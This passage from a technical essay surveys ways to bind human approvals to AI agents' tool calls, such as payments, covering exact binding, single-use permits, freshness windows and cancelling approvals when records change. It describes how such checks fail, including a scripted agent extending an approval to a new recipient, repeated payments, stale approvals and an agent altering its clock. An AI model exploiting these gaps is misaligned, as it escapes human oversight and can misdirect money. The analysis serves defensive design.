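- **It refuses an equivalent call.** The effects are the same, but N(a) ≠ N(b). The officer has to approve again.
- **It accepts a different call.** N(a) = N(b), but the effects differ. A payment nobody approved goes out under someone's approval.

Reducing one error can increase the other, because any normalization step that merges two spellings of one call may also merge two different calls. Kodathala and colleagues convert email addresses to lower case, which is nearly always right, although the mail standard lets a server treat Ana@ and ana@ as different mailboxes. They also describe reducing web addresses to scheme, host, port and path. If the software applies this to the argument it hashes, it would give the same digest to two addresses that differ only after the question mark, where many services put the order number or the command.

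For a payment, accepting a different call is worse than refusing an equivalent one, so N should merge two spellings only when someone is sure that they mean the same thing. But needless refusals also do harm, because an officer who has to approve the same payment three times over a formatting difference learns to click without reading. Dispatching the stored call avoids most of these repeats, since the software then has nothing to compare unless the agent sends its arguments again. The software still has to decide whether two calls are the same when the agent proposes a payment again, for instance after a crash.

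### The payments precedent

European payment law has required a form of binding for years. When a customer pays online, the bank must usually apply strong customer authentication: it asks for at least two elements from the categories of what the customer knows, has or is, and these produce an authentication code. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds a requirement called dynamic linking, which has four parts:

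- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

Article 4 adds that the bank may accept each code only once.

Dynamic linking is binding to selected arguments, because k keeps the payee and the amount but not the date or the payment reference. The regulation's recitals do not require a specific technology, and they mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible solutions (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018).

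Some devices that generate authentication codes accept only digits, while an IBAN, the international form of a bank account number, often contains letters. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* responds to a question about whether the digits alone are enough. It states that the regulation does not specify how to identify the payee, so the code can include a meaningful part of the IBAN, or none of it, as long as the bank meets the four requirements. A change of payee must still invalidate the code, so a bank that leaves out the IBAN has to detect the change in some other way, presumably by comparing the payment with details stored on its own server. The European Banking Authority has also said that the payer's device does not have to compute the code.

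Binding an approval to selected arguments can miss changes within a batch. For a batch of payments, Article 5 requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. Suppose a company approves €420 for Halden Paper and €9,000 for Brandt Freight. Swapping the two amounts leaves the total and the payees unchanged, so a code computed only from those would not reveal the swap, but a digest of the whole batch would. The regulation separately requires banks to protect the integrity of amounts and payees throughout the process, which should prevent the swap. In a question to the European Banking Authority, the submitter worried that a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. A hash has the same length for one payment as for ten thousand, so size does not prevent binding the whole file, though getting a person to check it is a separate problem.

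The precedent is better support for the general idea than for the choice of two arguments. A legislator could name the payee and amount because every payment has both, and together they determine most of the possible loss. An agent's tools share no such pair of arguments. An email, for example, may cause harm through its recipient, text or attachment.

### Microsoft's action-bound approval protocol

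The Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, includes the most developed protocol of this kind from a large company. In Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, the toolkit sits between an agent and the servers that provide its tools, and it allows a call, denies it or requires approval. The announcement also lists approval workflows with quorum logic, in which a set number of approvers must agree.

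The project accepted its decision record ADR 0030, titled "Use an action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol", on 11 June 2026. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the protocol has five main elements:

- It hashes a description of the whole action, encoded under RFC 8785.
- It uses up an approval when the action executes.
- It refuses the action if any check fails.
- It writes a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so that a later alteration is detectable.
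- It does not accept a language model's output where the protocol calls for a person.

Kodathala and colleagues also ran the code and called it the strongest of the other groups' designs they tested. When the arguments changed after approval, the software reported a mismatch and refused the call. Adding a field to the call also changed the digest. Their praise is more credible because they have a competing system. They say its description of actions, single-use approvals and log are essentially the same constructions as Microsoft's.

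The code has a flaw in how it encodes decimal numbers. It writes them in Python's format instead of the one RFC 8785 prescribes, as the project's documentation acknowledges. For three of five sample numbers, a checking program in another language would compute a different digest and refuse a call that had been approved. This is a milder error than accepting a call that had not been approved. Under the protocol, the approver does not sign the digest. The protocol also leaves some matters to the surrounding software, including how to display a request and how many requests an agent may open. In the test, the module opened 50 pending requests without enforcing a limit.

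Kodathala and colleagues proved a version of the bound rule for their own design. Using Tamarin, a program that checks proofs about security protocols, they verified that if an action executes under an approval, a person approved that same action for that same request beforehand, across any number of sessions. The proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the display, that nobody else can register an approving device for that person, and that the page displaying the request is honest. Tamarin found a counterexample when any one of these assumptions was removed. The proof concerns a model of the design, so a mistake in the implementation could still break the rule. When the researchers modelled an approval that is not tied to an action, the binding property failed, though each approval could still be used only once.

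In their October 2026 audit of ten agent runtimes that developers use, Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three tied the approval to the exact call, one did so partly, and four allowed the call to change after approval.

### Grants

An officer who pays Halden Paper every week may not want to approve each invoice. A grant is an approval of a pattern. Formally, a pattern P is a condition that software can evaluate on any call, so P(a) is true or false for every action a. Write grant(P) for a confirmation event in which a person approves the pattern. For every action a, the rule becomes

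G(exec(a) → (O confirm(a) ∨ ∃P (P(a) ∧ O grant(P))))

where "∨" means "or". In words, a person must have approved either this exact call or a pattern that this call matches.

An exact approval is a grant whose pattern matches a single call. Weaker bindings are grants too. Binding by tool name corresponds to the pattern "the tool is pay", and binding by session corresponds to a pattern that every call matches. Software that binds this loosely therefore issues a grant each time someone approves what looks like a single payment. An explicit grant is less misleading, because the person can see that their approval covers later calls.

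If the officer grants approval for the pattern "payee Halden Paper, account ending 7710, at most €500, any invoice number", the agent can pay a dozen small invoices without asking again. For each payment, the trace then contains the officer's acceptance of a description that the payment fits, whereas an exact approval would leave the officer's answer to a request for that payment. The agent chooses the invoice and any amount up to €500, so it may pay a duplicate, or an invoice for paper that never arrived. The officer could not have caught either problem when approving the pattern, because the invoice did not exist yet.

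How much control a user gives up by issuing a grant depends on which arguments the grant doesn't fix. The two exemptions from strong customer authentication that most resemble grants differ in this respect. Under Article 14 of the regulation, the customer authenticates when setting up a series of recurring payments of the same amount to the same payee, and the bank may then skip authentication for the later payments. Under Article 13, the customer authenticates when adding a payee to a list of trusted beneficiaries, and the bank may then skip authentication for payments of any amount to that payee, although it must still monitor transactions for fraud.

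The system by Kodathala and colleagues offers an "allow similar" option and is stricter than either. Software outside the agent's reach builds the pattern from the call the person has just approved. Every argument keeps its approved value unless the grant explicitly frees it. A grant can free only amounts, up to a cap, and free text, up to a length limit, so recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. Each grant applies to one tool in one session and has an expiry, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. Under these rules, the officer's Halden Paper grant would also have to fix the invoice number, making it of little use for weekly invoices, unless the tool treated the number as free text. The proof in Tamarin covers the tool, the recipient and the cap on the amount, but not the free text, which could contain anything within the length limit.

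According to Kodathala and colleagues, who reviewed the code without running it, OpenClaw ties an "allow always" approval to the command's full list of arguments and the folder in which it runs. Very little about the command can change under that approval, so the user mainly gives up the chance to reconsider the same command later.

A grant also makes a careless approval more harmful, because one click can cover later calls. In one scripted scenario, an agent tried to extend an approval to a new recipient. When a simulated approver clicked through 30% of requests without reading them, the agent succeeded in 30% of runs without grants and 70% with them. When the approver read the main fields but sometimes missed a difference, grants reduced the rate from 20% to zero. Each figure comes from 20 runs and assumed error rates, so the direction of the effects matters more than their size.

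## How many times and for how long an approval holds

The bound rule, G(exec(a) → O confirm(a)), ties the officer's approval to exact payment details, but it doesn't limit how many times the agent makes that payment. Suppose the officer approves pay(Halden Paper, account ending 7710, €420, 1041) at 09:14, and the agent dispatches it at 09:16, 09:17 and 09:18. Since O confirm(a) stays true after the approval, all three dispatches satisfy the rule, and the company pays €1,260 for a €420 invoice.

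Agents do repeat calls. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a program between agents and simulated customer-service systems to check each tool call against a written policy. An agent built on the small model Qwen3.5-2B made about 1.9 attempts per refused action when the program gave no reason for refusing, and 1.4 when it named the broken rule. An agent may well also repeat a call after it receives an error message or loses the record of a payment through context compaction.

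### Single use without identifiers

The operator S can express that an approval has not been used yet. For every action a,

G(exec(a) → Y(¬exec(a) S confirm(a)))

Before the agent dispatches a payment, the trace must contain an approval of that payment and no dispatch of it since that approval. The rule needs Y because S includes the current event. ¬exec(a) is false at the event that dispatches the payment, so without Y the monitor would block even the first payment.

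In the Halden session, the payment at 09:16 passes and the one at 09:17 fails, because a dispatch now comes between it and the approval. But the rule refuses some payments it should allow. Suppose invoice 1050 for €840 is payable in two equal instalments. The officer approves both in one sitting, and the agent then makes the same call twice, a = pay(Halden Paper, account ending 7710, €420, 1050).

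| Event | What happens | ¬exec(a) S confirm(a) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The officer approves request R-21, the first instalment | true |
| 2 | The officer approves request R-22, the second instalment | true |
| 3 | The agent proposes a, and the monitor allows it | false |
| 4 | The agent proposes a again, and the monitor refuses it | false |

If the officer had approved one instalment, waited for the payment and then approved the other, both would have passed.

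The monitor could count approvals and allow a payment as long as there have been more approvals of it than dispatches. No formula of linear temporal logic can express this rule without a fixed upper limit on the count, but a program can check it easily. However, if the officer double-clicks and the software logs two decisions on one request, the trace contains two approvals of the same call, and the monitor would let the agent pay twice. Neither method can distinguish an officer who approved two instalments from one who clicked twice, because confirm(a) does not include the request that the officer was answering.

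### Single use with identifiers

The request identifier supplies the missing information. Let confirm(a, r) be true of a decision that approves request r for exactly the call a, and let each dispatch cite one request. For every action a, the rule becomes

G(exec(a) → ∃r (cites(r) ∧ O confirm(a, r) ∧ ¬Y O cites(r)))

The last part requires that no earlier dispatch cited r. Both instalments now pass, one under R-21 and the other under R-22. A double click produces two decisions with the same identifier, so the agent can pay only once.

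This rule limits the use of each approval, not the action itself. One policy that Sankar and colleagues tested let an agent modify each retail order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's instructions to its agents. Across five models, 158 of the calls that the program stopped had broken the once-only limit. Some of them were presumably changes that a customer wanted and the shop allowed.

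### Injective agreement

Researchers who study login and key-exchange protocols drew the same distinctions in the 1990s. Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, ordered the guarantees that an initiator can have about a responder when the initiator completes a run of a protocol. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, write the four levels as formulas over traces, where "Commit" marks the initiator's completion of a run and "Running" marks the responder's part in one. A confirmation rule fits the same pattern if a dispatch is treated as Commit and the officer's decision as Running.

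| Lowe's level | What the initiator knows about the responder | Corresponding confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | It has taken part in some run, with anyone | The officer has confirmed something |
| Weak agreement | It has taken part in a run with this initiator | The officer has confirmed something for this agent |
| Non-injective agreement | It also agreed on the data | The officer has confirmed this exact payment |
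| Injective agreement | In addition, each of its runs matches at most one completed run of the initiator | Each approval authorizes at most one payment |

Injective agreement allows only one Commit with the same data n in a trace. If n contained only the payment's arguments, this would forbid a second instalment with the same arguments, even if it had its own approval. So n must also include something unique to each run, which in a confirmation rule is the request identifier.

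The formulas do not have to require that Running come before Commit, because Wilson and colleagues prove that adding this requirement would not change which protocols satisfy them. If a protocol allowed Commit to happen first, an attacker could cut the connection at that moment and leave a run with no Running, which would violate the formula anyway. This argument depends on considering every run that the protocol allows. A monitor checks only one trace, so a confirmation rule has to require the order explicitly, as O does.

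Wilson and colleagues point out that an earlier formal verification of a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web connections, proved agreement on data but not injectivity. It therefore did not show that the protocol prevents replays, although this does not mean that replays were possible. Similarly, a developer who proves only that every payment matches some approval has not shown that one approval can't be used for several payments.

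Wilson and colleagues also add "one-way" versions of the two strongest levels, in which the responder agrees on the data but may not know who the initiator is. Under a one-way confirmation rule, the officer would approve a payment without settling which agent may make it, so another agent could use the approval. Including the agent and session in the action digest, as Kodathala and colleagues do, prevents this.

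### Consumable permits in Agenra

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built single-use approvals into a working system called Agenra, a language for writing an agent's permissions. Its core checks every tool call before the tool runs, and is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

An application can require exact-call approval for a tool. The core then keeps two sets, Π for the permits that a reviewer has issued and U for those that calls have used up. Each permit carries a signature made up of the operation, the values of its arguments and the identifiers under which the system stored those values. A protected call goes through four steps:

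1. The core looks for a permit in Π but not in U whose signature matches the call. If there is none, it rejects the call.
2. It applies the other rules, such as limits on who may receive which data. If they block the call, the permit stays unused.
3. If they allow the call, the core moves the permit into U.
4. The tool runs.

By Theorem 9.1, every protected dispatch has passed the other rules and used up a matching permit issued earlier in the same task. A permit can cover at most one dispatch, even if the tool then fails. The theorem holds because issuing only adds new permits, a permit enters U only when the core allows a matching call, and no permit leaves U.

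The theorem assumes that only the trusted part of the application can issue permits, that stored values never change, and that every protected call passes through the core. The core must also handle calls one at a time. Otherwise, it could accept two copies of a call before either had used the permit. Agenra enforces this by holding a lock until it has processed the result of a call. The proof does not cover the Python software that connects the core to the tools, so an error there could still run a different call from the one the core checked.

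Shivakumar and colleagues also searched a model of a small application that sends a report by email. The modelled reviewer approved every send the agent proposed. With a limit of one send per task, a search of every sequence of up to eight events (about 12.3 million nodes) found no violation. When they raised the limit to two, the search found a run that sent the report twice, with a fresh approval each time. Limiting each approval to one use would not alone have prevented this. In the invoice example, an agent that requests the same payment twice can get two genuine approvals from a tired officer, so the company also needs a limit on payments per invoice.

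The evidence for permits consists of proofs, searches and scripted replays. Shivakumar and colleagues also ran trials with live models, but the main email trials used an earlier policy without exact-call approval. These trials therefore do not show how often real agents would lose a permit and have to ask again.

### Failed calls and automatic retries

Agenra does not return a permit when the tool fails. The main argument for this is that an error may not show whether the action went through. A payment may time out because the request never reached the bank, or because the bank paid and its reply got lost. The agent gets the same error in both cases. If the software returned the permit after every error, an automatic retry could pay the invoice twice on one approval from the officer.

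If an approval stays spent after a timeout, the agent must ask again before retrying. Suppose the agent makes 200 payments a week, 1% of them time out, and half of those have in fact gone through. Restoring the approval and retrying automatically would produce about one duplicate payment a week, while keeping it spent would send the officer about two extra requests. The extra requests seem clearly worthwhile for payments, although these rates are only an illustration. For an action that does no further harm when repeated, such as deleting a message that is already gone, a strict rule adds prompts without any benefit.

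Sankar and colleagues made a similar choice, but their program records more detail. It reserves the action in the log before the tool runs, which also blocks a second copy of the call while the first is in progress. It later records success, failure or an unknown outcome. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place and the program does not retry automatically. Recording definite failures separately makes it possible to treat them differently. If the bank replies that the account is closed, for example, no money has moved, so returning the approval would be safe in principle, though retrying the same call would be of little use.

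Some software does refund failed attempts. Dyad, an open-source application builder that Shivakumar and colleagues examined, gives users a quota of free messages and refunds any that fail. That is reasonable because an extra free message costs the company little and a lost one annoys the user.

A monitor also cannot detect retries that happen inside a tool. Many network libraries resend a request when the connection drops, so the trace may show one dispatch while the bank receives two payment orders. Theorem 9.1 limits dispatches on the agent's side, and Shivakumar and colleagues explicitly exclude any guarantee that the remote service acts exactly once.

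The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with each request. A service that has already handled a key returns the earlier result instead of acting again. The approval request's identifier can serve as this key, so every attempt to make the payment under R-17 carries the same key. A company could then relax the single-use condition and let the agent repeat the same call under one approval, because the bank would pay only once. Services often store keys for a limited time, so this exception needs a time limit too.

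Without such a key, the agent should check the payment's status before it asks again. The new request should mention the earlier attempt, since the officer might otherwise mistake it for a routine one.

### An identical value computed twice

Agenra also refuses some calls that have exactly the approved content. It gives each tool result a new identifier, even when the contents match, and the identifier is part of the permit's signature. If a reviewer approves sending a summary to Alice, and the agent then runs the summarizing tool again and gets the same text, the old permit does not cover the new copy.

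Agenra tracks where data came from, so its rules can require that the body of an email came from a particular tool, such as one that removes private fields. Identical text from a different tool does not satisfy that rule, because text alone does not show its source. An approval therefore applies to a value with a known history.

This seems stricter than a confirmation rule needs to be. The same text sent to the same address has the same effect, and Agenra applies its origin rules to every call, with or without a permit, so they would still catch a message body that came from the wrong tool. Under the stricter rule, an agent that loses its results in a crash and recomputes them has to ask the reviewer to approve the same thing again.

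### Freshness windows

Single use does not prevent an agent from using an approval late, because an unused approval never expires under the rule with identifiers.

Wilson and colleagues formally prove Lowe's suggestion that protocols can achieve both injectivity and recency by using unique, unpredictable nonces (values that a party uses only once). If request identifiers have these properties, nobody can approve a request before it exists, so the decision must come after the request. But the request may be a week old when the payment goes out.

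A freshness window closes this gap by setting the longest time allowed between an approval and the dispatch that relies on it. To write one, each event needs a timestamp, and the operator O needs a bound. The statement O≤D φ is true at an event if φ is true at that event or at an earlier one no more than D before it. For every action a, the rule becomes

G(exec(a) → ∃r (cites(r) ∧ O≤D confirm(a, r) ∧ ¬Y O cites(r)))

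The first O has a time bound, but the second does not, because a used approval should stay invalid no matter how long ago the agent used it.

The policy language by Sankar and colleagues has bounded versions of "previously", "once" and "since". They proved that their program for evaluating these operators matches the operators' formal definition on every possible trace. One set of their policies requires a single-use confirmation from the last ten minutes for sensitive actions. But nobody could give a confirmation in the experiments with those policies, so the experiments don't show whether ten minutes is a good length.

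#### Which moment starts the clock

Suppose the agent requests a payment at 08:20, the software displays the request to the officer at 09:12, the officer approves it at 09:14, and the agent dispatches the payment at 09:25. With a 15-minute window, the payment passes if the clock starts at the decision (11 minutes) or the display (13 minutes), but fails if it starts at the request (65 minutes).

If an approval's time limit starts at the request, it can run out while the request waits in a queue. An officer who returns from lunch to 20 requests might find them all expired, and the agent would have to submit them again. Starting the limit at the decision avoids this but ignores the age of the information the officer relied on. An officer might open a request, leave for two hours, and then approve it without refreshing the screen.

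Two bounds handle this better:

O≤10min (confirm(a, r) ∧ O≤5min display(r))

The officer must decide within five minutes of the display, and the agent must act within ten minutes of the decision. The display is then at most 15 minutes old when the money leaves. The two limits add up because the five-minute limit counts back from the decision, as nested windows do in the language by Sankar and colleagues. The supplier's details are equally recent only if the software fetched them when it displayed them. If it showed a copy saved at 08:20, the details are 65 minutes old when the money leaves, and the rule should count from when the software fetched them.

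#### Whose clock

The monitor should put its own timestamp on both the decision and the dispatch. If the officer's phone supplies the time of the decision and runs three minutes fast, the approval window becomes three minutes longer. An agent that can change the clock on its own machine could extend the window indefinitely, so the monitor should not use that clock.

An ordinary system clock can also jump backwards when the computer corrects it. A monotonic clock never moves backwards, but on some systems it stops while the computer sleeps, so an approval from the previous evening could look a few minutes old in the morning. Its readings usually have no meaning on another machine or after a restart, so a monitor that restarts should treat outstanding approvals as expired.

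#### Seconds or steps

A window can also be a number of events. "Within the last three events" needs no new operator, because it can be written as φ ∨ Yφ ∨ YYφ, where the current event is one of the three. The strictest useful case is Y confirm(a, r), which requires the dispatch to directly follow the approval.

Counting steps is a good way to limit what the agent does between approval and dispatch, regardless of how fast the machine runs. But it does not limit how much the outside world changes, because an agent may take 50 steps in a minute or spend all night on one step, waiting for a report. When several agents share a trace, other agents' events would also use up the count. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by allowing a rule to be restricted to events that concern the same user, conversation or resource. For payments, seconds seem the better unit, because the danger is that the invoice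 or the supplier's details have changed since approval.

### The sudo time-out

Many Linux and macOS users already know a freshness window from sudo, a command that runs another command with administrator rights. After asking for the user's password, sudo does not ask again for a short time. The default is five minutes in version 1.9.17p2, according to *sudoers_timestamp(5)* (Miller, 2023), the manual page for the file that stores these times. Debian's older copy of the page gives 15 minutes, so the length depends on the version or the distribution.

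sudo uses a monotonic clock if the system has one, and where possible one that keeps running while the computer sleeps. It keeps a separate record for each terminal, so a password typed in one window does not cover another.

Sudo is a poor model for confirming payments in two ways. First, the password establishes who the user is but does not approve any particular command, so it is closer to a grant for the whole session. Second, the window slides, because sudo updates the stored time whenever the user runs a command through it. If a user types a password at 09:00 and then runs a command every four minutes, that one password covers 120 commands by 17:00. A fixed five-minute window would have required about 60 passwords.

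Agenra's lock prevents two calls from using one approval, whereas sudo locks its record so that several commands started together can share one password entry. If a payment rule copied sudo's behaviour, one approval could cover any number of payments as long as the agent never paused for five minutes.

### How long the window should be

A longer window leaves more time for something to change between the approval and the payment. Suppose the relevant record, such as the supplier's bank details, changes once a day on average, at times that are independent of one another and of the payments. The chance of at least one change within a time D is 1 − e^(−D/24h). The table gives this chance over the full length of several windows, at three rates of change.

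| Window | Changes once an hour | Changes once a day | Changes once a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 10 minutes | 15% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 8 hours | over 99.9% | 28% | 5% |

For a record that changes once a day, extending an approval from ten minutes to eight hours raises the chance of a change in that time about 40-fold. If the changes and approvals all happen during an eight-hour working day, the chance rises to about 2% for ten minutes and 63% for eight hours. The formula does not apply if someone times a change to fall between the approval and the payment.

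These are worst cases, because an agent usually acts soon after the approval. Suppose an agent makes 60 payments a day, and the delay between approval and dispatch averages five minutes, with many short delays and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The record changes once a day, at any hour. With an eight-hour window, almost no approvals expire, and about 0.35% of payments go out after the record has changed. With a ten-minute window, about 14% of approvals expire, so the officer gets roughly nine extra requests a day. The share of payments sent after the record has changed falls to 0.24%, or about one fewer such payment every 15 days.

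Under these assumptions, the shorter window requires about 140 extra approvals for each payment it stops from going out on old information. Many of those payments would have been fine, since most changes to a supplier's record do not affect where the money goes. If the change is a new bank account, preventing one wrong payment of €42,000 could justify many extra approvals, but only if the officer still reads the requests. The calculation favours a long window where delays are short and changes are rare, and a short one where the agent often waits hours before using an approval. If the software can detect a change to the record, cancelling the approval at that moment would avoid most of the extra requests.

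## Changes that cancel an approval

Exact binding, single use and a freshness window restrict which call runs and when, but the effect of that call can still change after approval. Suppose the company switches to a simpler tool, pay_supplier(supplier, amount, invoice), which looks up the bank account in the supplier file. At 09:14 the officer approves pay_supplier(S-0088, €420, 1041), when the file lists the account ending 7710 for Halden Paper. At 09:20 a bookkeeper changes the account to one ending 3095. At 09:22 the agent dispatches the call. The digest matches and the approval is unused and eight minutes old, so the money goes to the new account, which the officer never saw.

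Other tools have the same weakness:

| Approved call | Effect at approval | Effect at dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| pay_supplier(S-0088, €420, 1041) | €420 to the account ending 7710 | €420 to the account ending 3095 |
| send_email("suppliers", price list) | 40 recipients | 43 recipients, after someone added three members to the list |
| delete_invoices(status = "draft") | 12 rows deleted | 900 rows deleted, after an import marked old invoices as drafts |

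### Approving the effect

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* argues that an approval should apply to the effect a call will have. It uses the term "stale consent" for an approval that no longer matches that effect, and lists five causes: aliases that expand to something new, queries that the software evaluates again, defaults that it fills in late, pointers that someone can redirect (such as "latest version"), and other changes in the system's state.

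The proposed remedy, EffectGuard, is a wrapper around the agent's tools that works with any model. It first does a dry run, which works out what the call would change without changing it. The person then approves that list of changes, for example 12 named rows. Immediately before execution, EffectGuard checks that the effect still lies within the approved one. If eff(a, s) is the set of changes that call a would make in state s, the condition is

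eff(a, s_dispatch) ⊆ eff(a, s_approval)

So the deletion can go ahead if only 11 of the 12 rows still match, but not if a thirteenth has appeared.

The researchers tested this on 1,377 valid tool calls that language models proposed in four simulated domains, with four tool interface designs. When approval covered the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposed calls had a broader effect than the approved one. EffectGuard let none of these through and blocked no harmless calls. Snapshot locking also let none through, but it blocked some harmless calls. The 7.8% depends on how often the simulated state changed, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

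The first two steps of the action digest fill in defaults and resolve names. Approving resolved arguments worked well where it was possible, but it was possible in only 49.0% of cases, and it still allowed unsafe effects through redirected pointers and default values. Interfaces that accept a name or a query gave many more opportunities for stale consent than interfaces that accept concrete values. If send_email takes 40 addresses instead of the word "suppliers", a later change to the list cannot affect the approved call.

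Making only some of the approved changes can be worse than making all of them. For example, a transfer that debits one account without crediting the other is clearly worse than the approved transfer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, therefore require the actual changes to match the approved changes exactly. Where the database allows it, their system, EffectMatch, runs the real operation instead of a dry run. It does this inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo, and compares the actual changes with the approved ones before making them permanent. In their example, the application approves marking an invoice as paid, but a database trigger (a rule that runs automatically after a change) also inserts a notification. EffectMatch detects the extra row and undoes both changes.

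In tests on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch allowed every correct execution and blocked every incorrect one tested. A company cannot hold a bank transfer open this way, so it would still need a prediction for payments.

### The invalidation rule

The operator S can express that nothing relevant has changed since the approval. Let exec(a, r) be true of an event that dispatches call a and cites request r, and let changed(a) be true of an event that records a change to something the approval of a relied on. For every action a and request r,

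G(exec(a, r) → (¬changed(a) S confirm(a, r)))

The officer's approval makes the part in brackets true at 09:14. The bookkeeper's edit makes it false at 09:20, and it stays false until the officer approves again. The payment at 09:22 therefore fails.

Under a useful definition, changed(a) is true of some events but not all. If it is never true, the rule only requires that the call was approved earlier. If it is true of every event, the rule blocks every call, because the dispatch itself comes after the approval and counts as a change.

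The software also has to detect the change, since a bookkeeper's edit is not one of the agent's events and will not appear in the trace. The supplier system can send a notice of each edit, which the monitor records as an event. Or the monitor can store the relevant values at approval, read them again at dispatch, and record a change if they differ. If a notice is lost, an approval that should be cancelled stays in force, whereas rereading fails visibly if the supplier system is down. But rereading cannot detect an account that someone changed at 09:20 and changed back at 09:21. This hardly matters for a payment at 09:22, because the money goes to the right account, though the company may want to know who made the edits.

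The formula also misses changes made after a request is displayed but before it is approved. Suppose the software displays the request at 09:12, the account changes at 09:13, and the officer approves at 09:14. The officer is relying on an outdated screen, but the formula still holds because no change follows the approval. Replacing confirm(a, r) after the S with display(r), and requiring the approval separately, solves this. Sankar and colleagues get the same result by tying each approval to the details shown to the user and to the revision of the underlying state.

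### Three definitions of change

In code review, a later change to the code can cancel an approval. On GitHub, a developer proposes changes to a shared program in a pull request, and a reviewer approves them before they merge into the main version. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an optional setting stores the diff (the set of changes) that the reviewer approved and dismisses the approval if the diff later changes, which can happen when the developer pushes new commits or a related pull request merges first. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends the setting because a developer could otherwise replace the approved code with something the reviewer never saw.

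Atlassian's Bitbucket now offers a looser rule for which changes cancel an approval, while GitHub has tightened its rule. Bitbucket had a setting that reset approvals whenever someone modified the developer's branch, so even an edit to a commit message could reset them. Atlassian's *We are introducing a new premium merge condition in the repository settings* describes a new option that keeps the approvals if the diff is the same. Since June 2023, GitHub has also dismissed approvals when the merge base changes, according to its *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023). The merge base is the last commit that the developer's branch and the main version have in common.

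Even an unchanged diff can have a different effect. If a colleague renames a function that the pull request calls, the approved lines stay the same but the merged program fails.

For an agent's actions, the main choices are these:

| Definition | changed(a) is true when | What it misses | When it forces a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | The system, or the record that the call concerns, has a new version | Facts stored outside the system or record it watches | After every edit, including harmless ones |
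| Declared dependencies | A fact that someone listed for this tool no longer holds | Facts that nobody listed | Only when a listed fact changes |
| Recomputed effect | The call would now do something outside the approved effect | Changes that leave the effect alone but remove the reason for approving it, and effects that the dry run cannot predict | Only when the effect changes |

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, provide the best direct comparison. They defined 16 infrastructure operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and made another program change the database just before each operation took effect. Some of the changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless. They compared three main checks:

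- **Any change in the database** blocked all 1,600 harmless cases.
- **Any change to the record concerned** blocked 80% of them.
- **Declared conditions**, for example that a file has no remaining references, blocked none.

All three prevented every unsafe operation of the kinds the conditions were written for. The 80% reflects the mix of changes the researchers chose. In a separate test with 16 programs writing to the database, the check on the record needlessly blocked 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts, depending on how many of the changes were harmless.

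The researchers also tested five hazards that the declared conditions did not cover, and the declared-conditions check allowed all five. In one, the approval for a new role expired after the agent read it. The other two checks blocked the three hazards that changed the record itself but missed the two in which the relevant fact was in another table. Even the strictest definition therefore covers only the data it monitors.

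The choice of which changes cancel an approval can greatly affect how many requests the officer gets. Suppose the supplier file has 500 records, each of which changes once a day on average, and the agent makes 60 payments a day, with an average of five minutes between approval and dispatch. If any change to the file cancels an approval, the officer gets roughly 104 extra requests a day. If only a change to the supplier's own record counts, there is about one extra request every five days. If only a change to the bank account counts, and the account changes once every two years, there is about one a decade. The last definition produces the fewest requests, but it misses a note on Halden's record that says "do not pay, goods not delivered".

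A system can also cancel valid approvals if it compares the wrong representation of a fact. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) ties each action to the authorization that justified it. An early version compared the authorization's internal identifier, but another program sometimes regenerated the identifier without changing what the authorization allowed, so valid actions failed. The final version compares the authorization's content, such as who may act and under which policy. In a test where a separate program made the changes by fixed rules, it blocked all 4,403 actions that had become invalid and kept all 5,899 that were still valid. On a test suite written by other researchers, it allowed 25% of the invalid effects because the suite included conditions that the system did not represent.

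A check that compares only values can leave an approval in place when it should be cancelled. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes a constructed pipeline in which someone reissued a source document with the same value but a new revision number. Checks on the current values accepted work based on the old revision in all eight cases, whereas checks that reread which revision the work came from accepted none. Similarly, Halden could withdraw invoice 1041 and reissue it for the same €420 under a new number. The amount and account would be unchanged, but paying the old invoice could lead to paying twice.

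Recomputing the effect can miss changes that don't alter the action itself. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that blocklists a vendor after a payment to it has been approved. A dry run would show the same transfer as before, so it would miss the blocklisting. EffectMatch handles this case by also tying the approval to the current state of the task. A payment rule therefore probably needs both a recomputed effect, to catch a new account or a larger deletion, and a short list of declared facts, to catch a dispute or a blocklisting.

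The tool can also change. *ToolContractGate* (2026) notes that a tool can keep its name, inputs and "read-only" label while the service behind it starts to write records. Neither the call nor the supplier file would show this. Declaring the tool's version as a dependency helps if the provider publishes a new version identifier whenever the code changes.

### Files behind the approved file

An approval of the command "sh month_end.sh" can include a hash of the script, but that hash doesn't cover other files the script may read. Software deployment has many such cases, and Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often they arise. A reviewer typically approves one workflow file listing the commands to run, but those commands may load dozens of other files, some of which set the deployed system's permissions.

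Hossen defines a task's authority set as every file in the repository (the project's folder of code and history) that the run is configured to read. An approval has authority-set integrity if it covers every file in this set. It is also exact if it covers nothing else, so unrelated edits don't cancel it.

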